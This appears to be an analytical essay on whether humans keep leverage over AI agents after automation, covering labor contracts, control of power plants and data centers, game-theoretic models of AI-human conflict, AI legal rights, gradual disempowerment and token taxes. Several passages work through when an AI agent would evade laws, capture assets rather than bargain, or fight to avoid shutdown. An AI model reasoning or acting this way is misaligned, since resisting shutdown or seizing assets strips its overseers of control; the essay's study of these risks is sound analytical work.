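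A labor contract can protect jobs that machines could do. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Its current contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, bars fully automated terminals and allows partly automated equipment only on agreed terms. On the West Coast, a 2008 contract with a different union let employers automate, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have highly automated terminals.

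The longshoremen won their terms because the ports could not run without them. The contract keeps those terms in place until 2030, even if better machines arrive sooner. In the next negotiation, the union's bargaining power will depend on how much the ports still need its members and how much political support it can get.

Laws and contracts restrain a company that fears inspectors, lawsuits or strikes, but an AI agent that feared none of these could ignore its legal and contractual duties. Even an agent that obeyed a law requiring human workers could do so with little inconvenience, for instance by employing an operator who watched a screen and never had to act, or by moving its work to a country without such a law.

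### How strong, how broad and how lasting

| Reason to keep people | Strength | People covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cost less | Weak, since losing a worker costs no more than the machine that takes over | Possibly billions | Until their upkeep costs more than the machine |
| They are a reserve | Depends on whether the AI expects rescue more than revolt | Thousands, or millions if they must rebuild industry | Possibly very long, because nobody can test a backup against unknown faults |
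| A rule requires them | Strong while someone enforces it | A few thousand reactor operators and tens of thousands of dockworkers | Until repeal, expiry or the end of enforcement |

Once AI can replace them, most people could stay in work only if they cost less than the machines, and a rise in the price of food or energy could end that advantage. A government could make up the lost income. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income out of the gains from AI, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out its returns. Either would give people something to live on even if nobody needed their work, but only while their government could still collect the money.

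## Who controls the physical assets once machines can run them

A government can collect a tax on computing power only if it can penalize a company that refuses to pay, such as by closing its data centers. That power does not depend on whether people or robots repair the cooling pumps. An AI agent that has replaced its operators still needs chips and electricity, so anyone who can cut off the supply has some power over it.

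The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Once machines can do the work, an AI agent needs certain assets but not the people who used to run them.
2. Somebody can deny the agent access to those assets.
3. Losing access would cost the agent more than meeting that party's demands.
4. The agent has no cheaper way out, such as capturing the assets or building its own.
5. Therefore, the agent has a reason to do what the controller of the assets wants.

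The controller could be a company's board, a government, a few people who have the passwords, or another AI. Under this argument, the agent has no reason to protect anyone other than the controller unless the controller demands it.

The operators of the hypothetical power plant, which is worth 1,000 units to an agent over ten years, can't demand more than 5, the cost of a machine substitute for them. The plant's controller can demand more. Suppose that building another plant would cost 400. Capturing the existing one would cost 60, but the attempt would fail one time in five and leave the agent with nothing. The expected cost of capture is then 60 plus a fifth of 1,000, or 260. The controller can demand up to 260, because beyond that the agent would do better to attack. If stronger defenses raised the chance of failure to one half, the expected cost of capture would be 560, and the controller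 could demand up to 400 before the agent would do better to build a new plant.

### Four ways to control a power plant

Someone can control a plant by legally owning it, occupying the site, commanding its software, or having enough armed force to settle any dispute over it. Different parties may hold these forms of control. For example, Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Ukraine legally owns.

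| Form of control | What it allows | Who upholds it today | Who would decide if machines replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Selling, renting, altering or scrapping the asset | Judges, police and officials | Whoever commands the machines that enforce the law |
| Physical possession | Keeping others out, or cutting the power by hand | Guards and staff on site | Whoever commands the robots on site |
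| Digital control | Starting, stopping and adjusting equipment remotely | Staff with passwords | Whoever holds the passwords |
| Armed force | Overriding an owner, an occupier or an operator | Soldiers and police | Whoever commands the weapons |

AI systems are property under present law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an owner may copy, alter or delete an AI at will, and that police or even soldiers would probably take the owner's side if the AI resisted. They argue that law works partly by coordinating millions of people. A judge who ignored it would face penalties and could not expect others to follow. Machines that enforced the law would instead carry out their instructions, so anyone able to change those instructions could cancel a property right without persuading any official.

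Human enforcers also limit what their commanders can do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that a government must avoid antagonizing its soldiers and police too much, or doing too much harm to the communities they come from. Soldiers can also refuse an order. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits.

If machines took over the courts, the guard posts and the army, every form of control would depend on digital control. People would keep only the control they could exert by hand. If they could reach the equipment, they could stop a plant by opening a circuit breaker or cutting a cable, but they could not run the plant by hand.

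In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system that lets it quickly halt its models' work. But a halt order works only if the machines it passes through carry it out. If they don't, people can currently go to the data center and disconnect the power.

### Whether peace would pay

Chip fabs and data centers are easy to wreck, so a fight over them could leave both sides worse off than a bargain. Salib and Goldstein built a simple game, with illustrative payoffs, to work out when peace would be the better choice. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes it as one of the first explicit game-theoretic analyses of relations between people and advanced AI. In the game, people can attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI can attack by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals.

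| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

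Salib and Goldstein propose to change the game's payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and courts could enforce each one. If every deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Peace still requires trust, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous might show that people mean to cooperate.

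The calculation ignores the possibility that trade might end. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each deal has a chance e of being the last, the expected total for each side is

3 / e,

which exceeds 5,000 only if e is below 0.0006. With one deal a day, that allows about a 20 percent chance each year that trade will end. With one deal a year, it allows a chance of only 0.06 percent. An AI that expected to stop needing people within a few years would have much less reason to keep trading.

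A different calculation in the same article gives more weight to the fragility of the assets. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the AI had a 99 percent chance, it could expect 79.2 percent from war, and people could expect 0.8 percent. Both sides would still prefer peace, but people could get at most 20.8 percent from a deal. If the AI could also take everything undamaged, that maximum would fall to 1 percent.

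People could strengthen their position by ensuring that a war with AI would be destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They expect this would hurt an AI far more than it hurt people, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware. But whoever controlled the system could also use it to threaten other people, and a false alarm could wreck the chip industry.

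#### Selling, renting and giving away the assets

The proposal could also weaken the control that gives humans leverage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade in resources would keep the peace "only until the resources were reallocated", and they rely on the value of human labor to keep trade going after that. If human labor had also lost its value, an owner who sold a data center to an AI would lose the leverage it provided, while one who rented it out by the month would keep that leverage until the AI could get a data center of its own.

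Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the new rights. For example, AIs would be barred from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also admit that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, whatever rights it had.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Nobody would be allowed to take these away, just as nobody may take a person's organs. The proposal assumes that the AI would remain loyal for rational reasons, including its need for protection from other AIs. If that assumption proved wrong, people would have no lawful way to cut the AI off, because they would have given up control of the assets it needed most.

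Legal rights for AIs need not make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one, as some experts worry they would. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds that human rights often conflict and courts weigh them against each other. A court could do the same for an AI and the people it endangers, though someone would still have to be able to carry out the court's order.

### Whether control would provoke capture

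An AI that knows its owner can switch it off has a reason to take the switch. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) represents this as a game in which people choose between trusting an AI and shutting it down first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. The result depends on

Δ = value to the AI of confrontation − value to the AI of avoiding it.

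If Δ is negative, an AI that people trust does best to cooperate. If Δ is zero or positive, the only equilibrium is conflict, because people expect betrayal and try to act first. The threat of shutdown can raise Δ, because an AI that expects to lose everything anyway gives up little by fighting.

A threat to cut off an AI's access works only if obedience reliably preserves that access. Companies may find it hard to promise this, since they routinely replace old software with better versions. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company has a strong incentive to replace even a partly misaligned AI (one whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's). The company gets all the benefit of a better system, while everyone who might side with the company shares the risk that the AI retaliates. Owners may therefore make threats that the rest of society would rather they didn't.

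An agent could avoid a fight by building its own assets. Binder estimates that an automated economy can double its output every year or so. If the agent's own site grew that way, it could start with a tenth of the industrial capacity it needed and have the full amount after three or four doublings. But that estimate is for an economy that contains every industry, and a small site could not contain a chip fab or make its own lithography machines. Whoever controlled those would keep their leverage longer than the owner of a solar farm would.

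An agent could also move to another supplier. If 100 companies rent out similar data centers, none of them can demand much from it. They could demand more by agreeing on common terms, the kind of coalition Emerson describes, but Binder points out that such an agreement would be hard to maintain. If one US state banned the robots, builders would move to the next, and any country that let them in would soon be vastly richer. Control over AI is therefore strongest when few parties hold it, but those parties also gain the most power over everyone else.

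### States and economies that no longer need people

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which a small group of people controls AI. They could withhold essential software from a disfavored company or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. They would also have little reason to pay for schools or a basic income once they no longer needed anyone's work.

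Kulveit and colleagues examine the same problem without assuming that anyone is trying to seize power. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, and give two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't function without people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate influence, but that it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

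People have influence in the economy because it needs them. For over a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy. People earn money by working, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI did the work, the wages would stop and companies would have less reason to make things for people. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose customers to one that replaced them with AI. The process could begin before the machines were ready, because few people would spend years learning a skill they expected to lose its value.

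States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this dependence encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. If a government could tax AI companies, police the streets with machines and use software to draft its laws, it could ignore citizens with much less risk. It might also be able to predict and prevent protests. Elections could continue while the laws became too complicated for voters, or even politicians, to understand.

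Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas that ruin their believers tend to disappear with them, which limits the harm those ideas can do. That limit would no longer apply to ideas that AI systems could create and pass on among themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. People as a whole could lose control in either way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

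Having the government tax AI companies and share out the money would use one system to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who used to pay for their government would live on payments from it, so the government would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them.

The argument is probably too pessimistic about deliberate influence. Retired people mostly do not work or serve in armies, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. So a group can keep political power without being economically necessary. But retired people also have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire one day. A whole population without work would not have that support from workers.

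Once machines can run the infrastructure, an AI agent could still depend on it in a way that doesn't benefit most people. The agent would obey a government because the government controlled the power plants, but the government would no longer depend on its citizens.

### The evidence from oil-funded states

Oil-funded states, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because their governments get much of their income from an asset that needs few workers. Binder uses the comparison to warn that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". A small country with automated industry could also become a military power, since it wouldn't need many workers to make weapons or many soldiers to use them. If its economy doubled every year, a two-year lead would give it four times the production of a similar rival.

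Many studies have found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, but such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it began exporting oil, so oil can't explain how the monarchy arose. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that earlier studies covered too few years and did not properly account for lasting differences between countries. They compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. Their main result, already stated in a 2008 draft, was that they found no link between a country's reliance on oil or minerals and weaker democracy or incomplete democratization.

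In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross reexamined the data and concluded that this might be correct for the period before the 1970s. But they found that since about 1980, oil wealth has had a pronounced tendency to block transitions to democracy. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s gained control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil did political harm only once rulers controlled the money from it.

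*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviewed the wider research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. Ross has taken a side in the dispute, so the review does not settle it. Even if it is right, it shows that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power, not that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

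Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also compare AI-funded governments to rentier states, but they exaggerate when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments give citizens subsidies and public jobs but little say in how the country is run. A government funded by AI might likewise keep people comfortable without giving them any control.

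The comparison may also understate the danger. Rulers of oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and they need oil workers, whose strikes helped bring down the shah of Iran. A ruler with fully automated industry and security forces would need none of them.

### Keeping people necessary or keeping them in control

Governments could try to keep people necessary as workers, for example by legally requiring human operators. Or they could let machines do the work and try to keep people in control of the assets.

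Keeping people necessary spreads power widely. An AI or a dictator that depended on 100,000 line workers would have to win over or coerce most of them, and they could strike without anyone's permission. But reserving work for people would hold back growth more as machines improved. If a country reserved one essential task in 20 for people and its output doubled every year, Binder's reasoning implies that it would run short of workers after about four years. Five years after that, a rival without such a rule would be 32 times as large.

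Kulveit and colleagues expect such restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that keep the rule may fall behind those that don't. A rule requiring human workers also needs someone with enough power to enforce it, so it depends on people controlling the assets, which they can do without operating them.

Keeping people in control sacrifices less output, because the machines can work at full speed. But the assets people control could become unimportant. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. If people controlled only today's power plants and factories while total capacity doubled every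 year, they would control about 0.1 percent of the total after ten years. People would also have to control each new plant as machines built it.

Taxes would give the public a claim on new production without requiring it to own the plants. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models, which produce text in small units called tokens. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. The companies that supply the computing power would check the amounts. The money would go to the country where the customer used the model, so countries without data centers would also benefit. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax soon, while they still have an incentive to look after citizens.

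A token tax would protect people's income better than their political power, because it would make the government more like an oil state. Paying the money directly to citizens would help only a little. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut, though Alaskans could at least vote him out.

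Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI does not disempower people as long as they keep real decision rights, have alternatives to the system they are using, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. A halt system like OpenAI's gives a company's managers a decision right, but it does not ensure that a hospital or a power company could manage without the AI after a halt, and it gives the public no say in when to order one.

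One way to combine the two policies is to leave most work to machines but reserve for people the jobs that determine who controls the machines. These might include guarding data centers, commanding armed forces and authorizing software changes at power plants. This would require far fewer people than running the whole economy, so it would cost less, and those people could still refuse an unlawful order.

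A government could also divide control so that no single person could misuse it. Suppose some data centers could run only while at least five of nine keyholders renewed their permission each month. An AI or a dictator would have to win over five of them to keep the data centers running, and any five could shut them down by refusing. The keyholders would protect the public only if they answered to it, for example if voters or an elected parliament could replace them. This permission requirement would also have to be built into every new data center, including those that machines built for themselves.
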